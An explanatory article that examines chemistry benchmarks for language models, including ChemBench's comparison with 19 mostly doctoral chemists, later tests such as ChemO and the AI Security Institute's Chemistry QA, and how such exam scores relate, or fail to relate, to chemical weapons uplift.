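# Language models that outscore chemists on chemistry tests, and what this means for chemical weapons risk

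## What do chemistry tests for language models measure, and how are they linked to weapons?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to text. Researchers test models on chemistry because a model that is good at it may help people find new drugs and materials, and may also help someone make a poison. Since 2024, several tests have compared models with trained chemists. In the best known, ChemBench, the leading models scored above the chemists' average, which some readers took as a warning about chemical weapons. How seriously to take that warning depends on what the tests measure and how exam scores relate to making a weapon.

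A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. The tester sends each question to the model as text and marks the reply against a reference answer. Replies vary from one run to the next, so careful testers ask each question more than once. In *ChemInsight* (2026), Hu, Zou and colleagues put every question to each of ten models eight times and averaged the marks. Benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. *ChemPro* (2026) has 4,100 questions that run from basic to high-school chemistry, while the 203 main questions in *ChemInsight* should challenge chemistry majors at top-ranked universities. Testers are usually most interested in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. As those improve, a benchmark can reach saturation, when the top scores are so high that it no longer separates one model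 from another.

### What the questions ask for

Chemistry questions test recall, calculation, reasoning about structures and judgement, often several at once. Models are much better at some of these skills than at others, but a benchmark's "chemistry" label doesn't show how much it tests each one.

Recall means producing a fact that a chemist could look up, such as a property of a known compound. On single-step recall questions from Hu and colleagues, the reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) were right about 90% of the time.

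Language models are also relatively good at calculation. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) built ChemIQ, a benchmark of 816 questions. In one task, they gave a model numerical values for seven related molecules and asked for the value of an eighth. Every reasoning model scored between 95% and 100%, often by setting up a system of equations. Runcie and colleagues acknowledge that the task is mostly mathematics.

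Reasoning about structures is harder. Chemists draw molecules, but a text model needs them in writing, usually in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of characters. Ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC, depending on which end one starts from, and anyone who understands the molecule should treat the two strings alike. Runcie and colleagues tested whether models do by asking for the number of bonds on the shortest path between two points in a molecule. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 89% of these questions correctly when the strings followed a standard ordering. When the ordering was random, performance fell by roughly 40% at every reasoning setting. The most likely explanation is that the model relied partly on rules of thumb about the string and not on a full picture of the molecule.

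Hu and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer models. The ten models they tested correctly converted a compound's common name into SMILES between 29.4% and 56.6% of the time. Differences on questions that required a SMILES answer accounted for about 82% of the variation in the models' overall scores, so the overall score on that benchmark largely measures how well a model reads and writes SMILES. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro (released in November 2025), earned 54.8% of the marks for calculation and counting and 20.2% of those for working out a structure from context. The calculation figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 marks.

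Judgement means choosing between plausible answers when several considerations compete, as when a chemist predicts which of two possible products a reaction will favour. ChemInsight tests part of this as selectivity prediction, where the top score was 36%. Deciding what to do when an experiment has gone wrong also takes judgement, but written questions test this poorly because the chemist at the bench responds to things that nobody has put into words.

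A model can therefore score well on a benchmark that mostly tests recall and poorly on one that mostly tests work with chemical structures. Models' relative strengths also change quickly. On ChemIQ in 2025, models without reasoning training answered 3% to 7% of questions correctly, and reasoning models answered 50% to 57%.

### How the marking affects the score

The simplest format is multiple choice, which software can mark instantly and without dispute. But as Runcie and colleagues point out, a test-taker can often reach the answer by eliminating the wrong options, without having to construct the right one.

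Pure guessing inflates the score as well. Take a test with four options per question and a raw score of 55%. Somebody who knew nothing would still get about 25%. The standard correction subtracts the chance score and divides by the room left above chance:

(0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.40, or 40%.

On 100 four-option questions, a test-taker who knows 40 answers and guesses blindly at the other 60 will get about 15 of those right, for a score of about 55%. The correction assumes blind guessing, so it overstates firm knowledge when the test-taker can rule out some of the options. If they can always rule out two, about half their guesses will be right. Someone who firmly knows only 10 answers would then guess about 45 of the other 90 correctly and also score about 55%.

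Correcting for guessing doesn't change the ranking on any one test, but it widens the gaps between scores. *ChemArgus* (2026) cites early results on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, and the strongest GPT-4 set-up of the time scored 39%. With four options per question, those scores become about 53% and 19% after correction, and the gap grows from 26 points to almost 35. The correction matters even more for comparisons between tests. A model that scores 55% on a four-option test and 40% on a test with written answers may know the same amount in both cases, because the 55% also becomes 40% after correction.

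Written answers, usually called open-ended or free-form, remove most of the benefit of guessing but make it harder to decide what counts as correct. Software can do this for molecules. Hu and colleagues used a program that converts every SMILES string to one standard form before checking for an exact match, so CCO and OCC, which represent the same molecule, are both marked correct. For chemical names, Runcie and colleagues accepted any name that a separate program could translate back into the intended molecule. Earlier benchmarks had typically accepted only the exact name in a database, which penalised valid alternatives.

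Language models now often grade prose explanations, following written instructions. Hu and colleagues told their model judge to give zero to any answer that introduces a concept absent from both the question and the reference answer, even if the chemistry is true. Yet they grade one of their sample questions leniently, giving full marks for mentioning any one of five key phrases. They acknowledge that their judge may score some sound but unusual reasoning too low or too high. Formatting can also affect scores. Runcie and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, often ignored the answer format they had asked for. Its score rose from 24% to 50% after they wrote a program to extract the answers from its replies.

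An accuracy figure also doesn't measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty are correct. Calibration matters most to users who cannot check the answers, such as people without chemical training.

### Who sat the test on the human side

A human baseline is the score that a described group of people gets on the same questions as a model, and it helps readers interpret the model's score. The description matters because the baseline depends on who the people were, how long they had and which tools they could use. A change in any of these can reverse whether the model or the people come out ahead.

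ChemInsight is a useful case because human experts outscored the best model, 36.3% to 27.8%. The experts were chemistry majors at top-ranked universities, not working chemists with twenty years in one specialism. Hu and colleagues do not report how many people took part, how much time they had or what they were allowed to look up, so it is hard to know how much the 8.5-point lead means. On the simpler question set, they write, people using databases and drawing software are almost perfectly accurate at naming compounds and writing SMILES, the tasks on which the unaided models struggled. Without the software, many trained chemists would do far worse.

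*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers should report tests of chemical and biological ability. It asks them to report who was in the human comparison group, how testers recruited them, statistics on their performance, any differences between the human test and the model's, and what testers did to get people's best effort. It notes that some developers have described a model as above the human average without making clear how much expertise the humans had. People who are hurried, poorly motivated or working outside their own field score low, which makes the model look more capable than it is.

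### What counts as a chemical weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the treaty that bans these weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW, oversees it and publishes its text. Article II counts three kinds of thing as chemical weapons, whether together or apart:

- toxic chemicals and their precursors, unless the holder intends them for a purpose that the treaty allows and has them in types and quantities that fit that purpose;
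- munitions and devices whose specific design is to kill or injure by releasing such chemicals;
- equipment whose specific design is for direct use with those munitions and devices.

A toxic chemical, in this sense, is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals by acting chemically on life processes. A precursor is any reactant used at any stage in producing one. The allowed purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, military activity that does not use toxicity as a method of warfare, and law enforcement.

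The treaty lists some chemicals in Schedules to direct inspection, but its ban is not limited to them. According to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, any chemical that somebody intends for weapons purposes is a chemical weapon, whether or not it appears on a Schedule. One reason for this rule, called the general purpose criterion, is to cover toxic chemicals that nobody has developed yet, according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*. The criterion also covers chlorine, which is on no Schedule and is used by industry all over the world. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* cites it as a chemical that attackers have recently used as a weapon. Tear gas is lawful for police to use but prohibited as a method of warfare.

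The definition also overlaps with biology. Toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce, fall under both the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions, so a question about a toxin could reasonably appear in either a chemistry or a biology test.

If a chemical weapon differs from an industrial chemical in its purpose, then most of the knowledge behind the two is the same. Chemists call this knowledge, and the chemicals and equipment that go with it, dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, understanding how a molecule blocks an enzyme helps pharmacologists and would also help poisoners. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of scientific advisers, describes a well-known demonstration in which researchers redirected a commercial drug-discovery model, not a chatbot, to generate tens of thousands of molecules with very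 high predicted toxicity. The researchers did not have to teach the model weapons chemistry as a separate subject. For the same reason, benchmark designers cannot neatly sort questions into dangerous and harmless by topic, and a high score on ordinary chemistry is relevant to weapons but is not direct evidence about them.

### From a score to a claim about risk

The measure that matters for security is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other tools they already have, such as a search engine. If 30% of people with a search engine complete a task in a trial, and 45% of people who also have a model complete it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The model's own exam score is not part of this calculation. McCaslin and colleagues therefore distinguish benchmarks from human uplift studies, which often randomly assign people to work with or without the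 model.

Most published figures are nevertheless benchmark scores, which developers use as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for a dangerous ability they cannot responsibly test by having a model help with a real chemical weapon. A question set is cheap, harms no one and gives a comparable number for each new model in the short time before release. The reasoning is that a model can hardly help with work whose chemistry it gets wrong, so a low score offers some reassurance.

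A high score is harder to interpret because a written test provides little evidence about the obstacles to illicit production or how AI might affect them. The OPCW's advisers list the historical obstacles as access to precursors, specialised equipment, supply chains, and extensive tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. They also think that AI planning tools can now do some of the work that used to require expertise, so these obstacles may change.

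Developers publish their results in a model report (also called a system card or model card), which describes a model's tests and safeguards. Many also have a safety policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A score can help show whether a model has reached a threshold only if someone has decided what score would count. For that reason, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers in their standard to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, though inconsistently, and a few were missing from every report.

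## What did ChemBench find when it compared models with chemists?

OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model released in September 2024, answered nearly twice as many ChemBench questions correctly as the best of the 19 chemists who took the same test. Many weaker models beat the chemists' average. Retellings often merge these two separate findings. Both depend on the choice of chemists, who were mostly doctoral students, and on the 236 questions they answered, a small selection from the full benchmark.

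### How the group built the test

ChemBench grew out of ChemNLP, an open effort to train general-purpose models for chemistry. Kevin Jablonka, who leads a polymer research group at Friedrich Schiller University Jena in Germany, was working on ChemNLP and recalls in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that he had no good way to evaluate such a model. Nobody can test every possible task, and he found no existing benchmark that suited him. He had just finished his doctorate and was starting his group, so collecting and reviewing questions became a daily team activity for its new members. He had expected this to take weeks, but it took months.

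The first preprint, *Are large language models superhuman chemists?*, came out in April 2024 and described about 7,000 question-answer pairs. The second version had just over 2,700, as did the paper that Mirza, Alampara and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, under a title that no longer mentions superhuman chemists. *A Benchmark Resource for Chemistry-Focused LLM Evaluation*, a set of reading notes on the published paper, gives the exact total as 2,788. Software for running the benchmark may use 2,786 because the public copy leaves out two duplicates, according to Inspect Evals' *ChemBench* page.

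The team gathered or wrote 1,039 of the questions by hand, drawing on university exams, chemistry olympiads and textbooks. They generated the other 1,749 semi-automatically, mostly from chemical databases. These cover facts such as the hazard symbols a compound's label must carry, acceptable daily intakes and oxidation states. A database that lists hazard symbols for thousands of compounds can supply thousands of questions, so these took little work to write. Models scored lower on them than on the questions gathered or written by hand.

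According to a Chemistry World article on the second preprint, reviewers checked every question for quality and difficulty, and the team took care that none was easy to find online. But a model trained on many textbooks will have been trained on the facts behind a textbook question, even if the question itself was not in its training data. The team also put the whole data set on public websites, with a distinctive string of characters so that developers can find it and exclude it from training data. The string only helps if developers look for it, so a high score from a model trained after 2024 is a little harder to trust than one from an earlier model.

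About 91% of the questions (2,544 of 2,788) are multiple choice, the format that Runcie and colleagues set out to avoid. In the chemical preference task, the model sees two molecules and must choose the one that a chemist would rather develop further at an early stage of drug discovery. The answer counted as right is the one that chemists in an earlier study chose. The ChemBench team sampled 1,000 such pairs. If all 1,000 count towards the overall score, they make up more than a third of it, and a model that guesses at random on them would gain about 18 percentage points.

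The models received the questions as text, with labels marking which parts were molecules, equations or units. They had no search engine or other software. The team set each model to pick the most probable next word every time, which makes its answers nearly repeatable, so they needed fewer repeat runs than Hu and colleagues later made. A program then looked for the final answer in each reply, and a second language model was used when the program failed to find one. Parsing the replies took a good deal of work, and Jablonka mentions Roman numerals and scientific notation among the cases that caused problems for early versions. Partly correct answers earned no credit.

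*ChemLLM* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a different benchmark, also called "ChemBench", with 4,100 multiple-choice questions to test a chemistry model trained at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The benchmark's nine tasks concern molecules and reactions, such as converting names and predicting a reaction's product or yield, and the model beat GPT-4 on six of them. The Jena benchmark also has nine parts in the Inspect Evals version (eight fields of chemistry plus the preference task), so "ChemBench's nine tasks" could mean either one. The number of questions is the quickest way to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues compared their model with other models, so a claim that a model beat chemists on "ChemBench" should refer to the Jena study.

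### The nineteen chemists

The group had questions and a way to mark them, but they didn't know what a good score was. Jablonka writes that he couldn't have said whether 20%, 50% or 80% would be impressive, and that the obvious solution was to give the test to chemists. He worked in a chemistry department, so he asked colleagues.

The group first had to build a website to test the volunteers. The questions stored molecules as SMILES strings, which most chemists don't read easily, so the site drew the structures instead. It also tracked each person's progress and kept a leaderboard, which may have encouraged the volunteers to try hard.

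At least 13 of the 19 volunteers were doctoral students. *A Benchmark Resource* has the most detailed breakdown: two researchers past the postdoctoral stage, 13 doctoral students with master's degrees and one person with a bachelor's degree. The notes do not give the qualifications of the other three. The analysis left out anyone with less than two years of experience in chemistry. Chemistry World calls the volunteers 19 human specialists, and the university's press release, *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry* (Körner), calls them experienced experts, but Jablonka describes the result as many models outperforming "the chemistry PhD students in our study".

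The volunteers answered ChemBench-Mini, a set of 236 questions that the team chose to balance topics and skills. At three minutes a question, it would take nearly 12 hours. On some questions, the volunteers could use a web search or chemical drawing software, but not a language model or another person's help.

The chemists had two advantages over the models. They were shown molecules as drawings instead of text strings, and they could use tools for part of the test. But the breadth of the test counted against them. Somebody who has spent three years on polymer chemistry has no particular reason to know the acceptable daily intake of a pesticide or the details of reactor design. GPQA's experts answered questions in their own field, while ChemBench's volunteers faced questions from across chemistry. This makes ChemBench a fair measure of what one chemist knows but a poor measure of what the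 profession knows, since working chemists ask colleagues about questions outside their field.

*Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 113 human baselines in AI evaluations and found shortcomings in commonly used methods. ChemBench's human group is better documented than ChemInsight's, but the sample is small, junior and drawn largely from people the ChemBench team could invite.

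### Scores by model

Two public tables of ChemBench scores disagree. LamaLab's *ChemBenchmark*, an earlier leaderboard from Jablonka's group, lists 15 models. TakeOverBench's *Chemical weapons development* page lists 19, with figures it credits to the group's later leaderboard. TakeOverBench tracks benchmarks it considers relevant to AI takeover, and it treats this one as a sign of weapons ability. Neither table has a row for the chemists.

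| Model | Earlier leaderboard | Later leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not listed | 66% |
| o1-preview | not listed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | not listed | 58% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36% | 52% |
| Claude 2 | 31% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 41% |

Most models scored between 13 and 21 points higher in one table than in the other. A model's knowledge is fixed once training ends, so the questions or the marking must have changed. Scores from the two tables therefore can't be compared directly.

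Some entries on the later leaderboard look wrong. GPT-4, which was second in the earlier table, falls below GPT-3.5, the model it replaced. DeepSeek R1, which the table above omits, scores 1%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report that ran parts of ChemBench on other models, reports 44.9% for a later release of R1 on the toxicity and safety questions alone. R1 often fails to follow answer formats, so it most likely scored 1% because the marking program couldn't find its answers.

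The rest of the later table makes sense. The reasoning model o1-preview is near the top, and larger models generally beat smaller ones. The differences among the leaders are small, and Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, is within six points of o1-preview. The table's newest entry, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025, so the table doesn't cover the frontier models of 2026.

### Beating the average and beating the best

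Sources agree that the top model beat the best of the 19 chemists. Chemistry World reports that it got double the top human's score, and *A Benchmark Resource* has "nearly a factor of two". If o1-preview's 64% comes from the same questions that the chemists answered, the best chemist got somewhat more than 32%. This estimate combines two sources that may not match, but it gives an idea of how hard the volunteers found the test. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so a third correct is not far above what guessing would earn, although guessing works less well on the questions with more than one correct option.

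Sources differ on how many models beat the average chemist. Chemistry World reports that all 31 did, and that even the worst did so by almost 50%. *A Benchmark Resource* says only that many did, which matches Jablonka's wording. The weaker claim is more believable. Galactica, an early science model that the notes list among those in the study, scored 15% on the earlier leaderboard. If a model with that score had beaten the average chemist by almost 50%, the chemists would have averaged a little over 10%. The list of models may also have changed between the second preprint and the published paper.

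The comparison with the average and the comparison with the best have different weaknesses, which an invented example can show. Suppose that 19 chemists take a test and average 40%, and that their individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of them score between 30% and 50%. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one group of 19 to another, is

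10 / √19 ≈ 2.3 points.

If the true average for this kind of chemist is 40%, about 95% of groups of 19 will average between roughly 35% and 45%. A model that scores 43% would outscore some groups but not others, depending on who signed up, while a model that scores 70% would beat the average of every such group. One unusual person can also shift the result, since replacing a volunteer who scored 40% with one who scored 80% raises the group's average by about two points.

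A larger group will usually have a higher top score, even if its members are no better at chemistry on average, because it has more chances to include somebody exceptional. With the same invented numbers, and assuming that scores follow a bell curve, the top score would typically be about 58% among 19 chemists, 65% among 100 and 72% among 1,000. The model at 70% would therefore beat the best of 19 or 100 chemists, but would probably lose to the best of 1,000.

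The best model scored nearly twice as high as the best volunteer, a lead too large to explain by chance in which 19 people took part. The kind of people who took part could still explain a good deal of it. Adding another 100 doctoral students wouldn't fix that, because the larger group would have the same gaps in expertise. Senior chemists answering in their own specialisms might have done much better, but ChemBench didn't test them. The weaker models had a smaller lead over the average volunteer, so for them both chance and the choice of volunteers matter.

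Summaries tend to lose these distinctions. *ChemArgus* describes the study in one line, reporting that GPT-4 performed at or above estimated human performance on large parts of the benchmark. Readers can't tell from this whether "human" means the average volunteer or the best one, or that the humans were mostly doctoral students. GPT-4 also wasn't the model that doubled the top score.

### Where the models did well and badly

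Models did best on general and technical chemistry, and worst on analytical chemistry and on toxicity and safety. They also did better on textbook-style questions than on questions the team generated from databases.

The models' results on safety depended on the kind of question. Some questions came from a certification exam under Germany's Chemical Prohibition Ordinance. According to *A Benchmark Resource*, GPT-4 got 71% on these and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 61%, both enough to pass, while the chemists got 3% on the exam questions included in their subset of the benchmark. Yet safety was one of the models' worst topics overall, because many of the other safety questions need facts from specialist databases such as PubChem. Jablonka told Chemistry World that models with search tools still used those sources unreliably. Neither of the two tool-using systems the team tested scored as well as the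 best models. One of them, PaperQA2, searches the scientific literature, which doesn't help when the fact is in a database.

The chemists' score of 3% is far below what guessing would earn if each question had one right answer, which suggests that the questions had several correct options and that partly correct answers got no credit. The exam presumably covers German rules that a chemist wouldn't know without preparing for it. The models' percentages may also refer to the whole exam, whereas the chemists saw only a sample. The gap between the models and the chemists is probably real, but it is better evidence of a difference in preparation than of a difference in skill at handling chemicals safely.

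Chemistry World reports that the models outscored the chemists on every topic, including those on which the models did badly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports newer models' results on the toxicity and safety questions, with scores between 40.7% and 47.6% for DeepSeek-V3, R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, but it gives no expert score for comparison.

Among basic tasks, models had the most trouble counting signals in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra. NMR is a standard laboratory technique that gives one signal for each set of equivalent atoms in a molecule. All six hydrogen atoms in benzene are equivalent, so they produce a single signal. A chemist can see this symmetry in a drawing of the molecule as a regular hexagon, but a model has to work it out from a line of characters. The leading model, o1-preview, got 22% of these questions right. Jablonka attributes this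 to models struggling to turn those characters into something they can reason about, such as which atoms connect to which.

On the chemical preference task, models often did no better than chance, including models that did well on other tasks. Human chemists agreed with one another reasonably often on the same pairs of molecules, so they were using some shared sense of what makes a molecule promising, which the models had not learned.

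The team also found that larger models did better and that complicated molecules were no harder for the models than simple ones. A person who works through a structure step by step should find a big, branched molecule harder than a small one. If size and complexity make no difference to a model's performance, the model may be relying on how closely a question resembles its training data. This evidence is indirect, and most of the models tested predate reasoning training. Runcie and colleagues later found that reasoning models got worse at matching up atoms as molecules grew, as one would expect if they work through the structure.

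### Confident wrong answers

The team asked some of the best models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. For most of them, the rating had little to do with whether the answer was right. *A Benchmark Resource* gives two examples from safety questions. GPT-4 gave a confidence of 1 to the one question it answered correctly and 4 to the six it got wrong, though with only seven questions this could be chance. On hazard symbols, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.0 on its correct answers and 1.83 on its wrong ones, a difference too small for a user to act on. That fits the general pattern, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better calibrated than GPT-4 overall, and Chemistry World calls its estimates reasonably reliable.

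Jablonka told Chemistry World that the last stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people prefer, "destroys calibration". People like decisive answers, so the model learns to sound sure. The ChemBench results can't confirm his explanation, because they don't compare the same model before and after that stage.

According to Körner, the chemists hesitated more, questioned their own conclusions and sometimes admitted that they couldn't answer with certainty, while the best models gave wrong answers with great confidence, most noticeably on NMR. This is a nuisance for trained chemists, who will often notice an odd prediction. But a student or member of the public who asks whether two household products are safe to mix may have only the model's confident tone to go on.

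### What Jablonka and others made of it

Jablonka stands by calling the models' results on these tests "superhuman". In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, he writes that he would try everything to recruit a student who did twice as well as everyone else in the exams, so chemists should perhaps be as keen to bring these models into their research. He also concludes that universities should reconsider what their exams are for if models excel at them.

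He also told Chemistry World that the safety certification result reflects a long-standing problem with using exams to measure performance. Gabriel dos Passos Gomes, a chemical data scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who was not part of the study, praised the work but similarly questioned how much of a good score comes from memory and how much from understanding. In the university's release, Jablonka describes the models as adding to human expertise, not replacing it.

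Hu and colleagues count ChemBench among the benchmarks that typically report a single number and so offer limited insight. That is a little harsh, since ChemBench also breaks its scores down by topic and labels each question by difficulty and by whether it needs knowledge, reasoning, calculation or intuition. But people mostly repeated the overall score. According to *A Benchmark Resource*, the ChemBench paper itself warns that overall scores can hide weaknesses in safety-critical areas.

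Jablonka's two conclusions are in tension. A high exam mark is a good reason to recruit a student because students who do well in exams usually have other abilities, such as reading a structure or noticing when a result makes no sense. Nobody has shown that this is true of models, and ChemBench has some evidence that it wasn't in 2024. The model that beat all 19 chemists on overall score miscounted the NMR signals nearly four times out of five.

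## Do models still lead chemists on later and harder chemistry tests?

The best models of 2025 outscored people with chemistry doctorates on written chemistry questions. Results are mixed on problems that depend on the structure of molecules. Chemistry students beat the best model on one hard test from 2026, while Google reports that its model met the gold-medal standard on the written exam of an international school contest. Most of these comparisons used models from 2025, and none compared a model with practising chemists doing laboratory work.

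### ChemBench stops in early 2025

ChemBench's later leaderboard ends in February 2025, so it is out of date for judging current models. TakeOverBench picked ChemBench over rival tests partly for its "regularly updated leaderboard", but by spring 2026 the TakeOverBench page listed the leaderboard as 13 months without an update.

Models have improved considerably since then, so their lead over the 19 volunteers has probably grown, but the leaderboard can't confirm this. Anyone who cites ChemBench in late 2026 to say that models "exceed chemists" is describing models from early 2025 or earlier. The claim may well hold for today's models too, but supporting it requires newer tests.

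### Newer tests with a human comparison

Three of the newer comparisons come from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests frontier models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 (AI Security Institute, *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, 2025), covers two years of its work on more than 30 models, the latest from October 2025. The report's main chemistry test, Chemistry QA ("question-answer"), has more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general chemistry. Some ask for help with an experiment that has gone wrong, and the Institute reports these separately as troubleshooting. Another set of troubleshooting questions includes photographs.

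Two more comparisons use the written exam of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students. *ChemLabs on ChemO* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) turned the exam into a benchmark called ChemO. Google ran its own model on the same exam and published the method in *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (Google DeepMind, 2026). The table also includes ChemInsight, the benchmark from Hu and colleagues on which people outscored models.

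| Test | Task | Items | Who the people were | People's score | Best model's score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry QA | Open-ended written questions | Over 280 | People with doctorates, or equivalent professionals | 48% | Higher; margin not stated | Dec 2025 |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | Written advice on failed experiments | Part of Chemistry QA | As above | 38% | Higher; margin not stated | Dec 2025 |
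| Troubleshooting with images | Advice based on laboratory photographs | 3 sets of questions | Experts | 42%, 48% and 64% | Higher for the first time in mid-2025 | Dec 2025 |
| ChemO | Olympiad written exam | 59 | Olympiad contestants of 2021 | About 75 (estimated gold cutoff) | 70.6 alone, 93.6 with added help | Nov 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think on the Olympiad | Same written exam | 9 problems | Olympiad gold medallists | Gold-medal standard | Gold-medal standard | Feb 2026 |
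| ChemInsight | Hard written questions | 203 | Chemistry majors | 36.3% | 27.8% | 2026 |

Chemistry QA is the strongest evidence in the table that models can outscore qualified people. Guessing earns little because the questions are open-ended. The AI Security Institute also developed them privately, so models are less likely to have trained on the answers than on those to the 2025 Olympiad, which were public months before Google's test. Models first passed the experts' average in the third quarter of 2024, according to a chart in the PDF edition of the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

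The size of the lead is less certain. In its summary, the Institute writes that models now exceed the expert baseline on open-ended questions "by up to 60%". That figure is for biology, where the experts averaged 38%, and it is a relative gain. A score 60% higher than 38% is

0.38 × 1.6 ≈ 0.61, or 61%,

which is 23 percentage points above the experts. The Institute gives no number for chemistry. If 60% is the most by which models lead on either set, the best chemistry score lies somewhere between 48% and 77%. The heading in the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* is that models "have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology". Beneath it, the Institute makes that claim only for biology, with chemistry "fast catching up".

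The expert group also included some people without a doctorate. The Institute's example of an "equivalent professional" is someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who might know a lot about regulation but little about why a reaction failed. If the chemistry group had many such members, its average score would understate what working chemists know.

### What the Olympiad results show

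The Olympiad exam is harder than most of ChemBench, and its questions include many diagrams. Contestants often have to draw their answers, but Xu and colleagues found that models made too many errors when drawing molecules and that software struggled to check the drawings. They therefore asked for a SMILES string wherever the exam asked for a structure. They marked the answers against the official scheme, with partial credit for some questions. Chemistry educators checked that the reworded questions still tested the same thing.

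The Olympiad doesn't publish its medal cutoffs, so the team estimated one from the 2021 exam. Contestants that year averaged 43.91 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 24.26. About 10% of contestants win gold, and on a bell curve the top 10% begins 1.28 standard deviations above the average:

43.91 + 1.28 × 24.26 ≈ 75.

The true cutoff for 2025 could easily differ from this estimate by several points. The 2021 questions were different, and real scores can't follow a bell curve exactly because they stop at 0 and 100. Xu and colleagues write that differences between years rule out a direct claim to a medal.

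Four models took the exam with the original text and images, and none reached 75. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64.2, the Chinese open model Qwen3-VL 59.6 and OpenAI's o3 59.0. The team then gave the models two kinds of help. A set of cooperating programs, all running on the same model, split each problem into parts, solved them and checked the answers, which raised Gemini's score to 75.4. Written descriptions of the images, such as a SMILES string for a drawn molecule, raised it to 80.3 alone and to 93.6 when combined with the cooperating programs.

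The score of 93.6 therefore reflects the whole set-up rather than the model alone. Contestants do not get checked transcriptions of the diagrams. The descriptions may also have contained part of the solutions, since they broke diagrams of reaction mechanisms into steps and labelled how the electrons move. Without help, the 2025 models scored a little below the estimated gold standard.

Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning mode of a newer Google model, seems to have closed that gap by February 2026. Google DeepMind ran the nine problems eight times and averaged the results. Gemini marked the answers, which is a weakness because a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Outside experts then confirmed that the result was at gold-medal level, which makes the claim more believable. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, limits the claim to the written exam, which leaves out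 the Olympiad's laboratory exam.

A gold-medal standard isn't a comparison with chemists, either. The contestants are teenagers who have trained for this exam. Many professional chemists would probably lose to the best contestants on topics they last studied as undergraduates, but beat them easily within their own specialism.

The students won on ChemInsight, where the best model was Gemini 3 Pro, from the same family as Deep Think. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different skills. Only 17 of ChemO's 59 sub-questions require a structure as the answer, while scores on ChemInsight depend mostly on how well a model reads and writes SMILES. An Olympiad problem also leads the contestant from one sub-question to the next, so a model can earn many of the marks without being reliable at the hardest part.

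### Recall and standard problems

Much of the models' success comes from calculation. ChemO's three physical chemistry problems, on pressurising tennis balls, solar desalination and carbon dioxide reduction, are mostly calculations and are worth 20 of the 100 points. All four unaided models scored between 18.3 and 19.5 on them, although their totals for the whole exam ranged from 59 to 71. Contestants' scores on these problems aren't available, but the average contestant in 2021 got less than half the marks on the whole exam.

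Newer models also do well on some tasks that older ones recently failed. When Runcie and colleagues asked models to count the carbon atoms in a SMILES string, GPT-4o was right 4% of the time, and o3-mini was right 70% to 92% of the time, depending on its reasoning setting. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 70% on their full ChemIQ benchmark, up from 57% for the best model in the original study. GPT-5 was essentially perfect on four of the eight question types, according to *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, a post on Blopig, the blog of the Oxford research group behind ChemIQ.

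Textbooks and papers repeatedly state the facts and demonstrate the methods behind these abilities, so a model has plenty to learn from. Questions that test them usually take only a few standard steps to answer. Models also benefit from their breadth on both Chemistry QA and ChemBench, because people have to specialise.

No test in the table compares models with specialists on their own subject. A specialist who has worked on one class of catalysts for twenty years, for example, will know which published results nobody can reproduce.

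### Structures, spectra and images

Models have long been weaker at chemistry that depends on a molecule's structure. *ChemEval* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on 42 chemistry tasks. General models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were good at understanding scientific papers and following instructions, but struggled with tasks that required a deeper grasp of molecular structure. Models trained specially for chemistry did better on the chemistry tasks but were worse at understanding papers.

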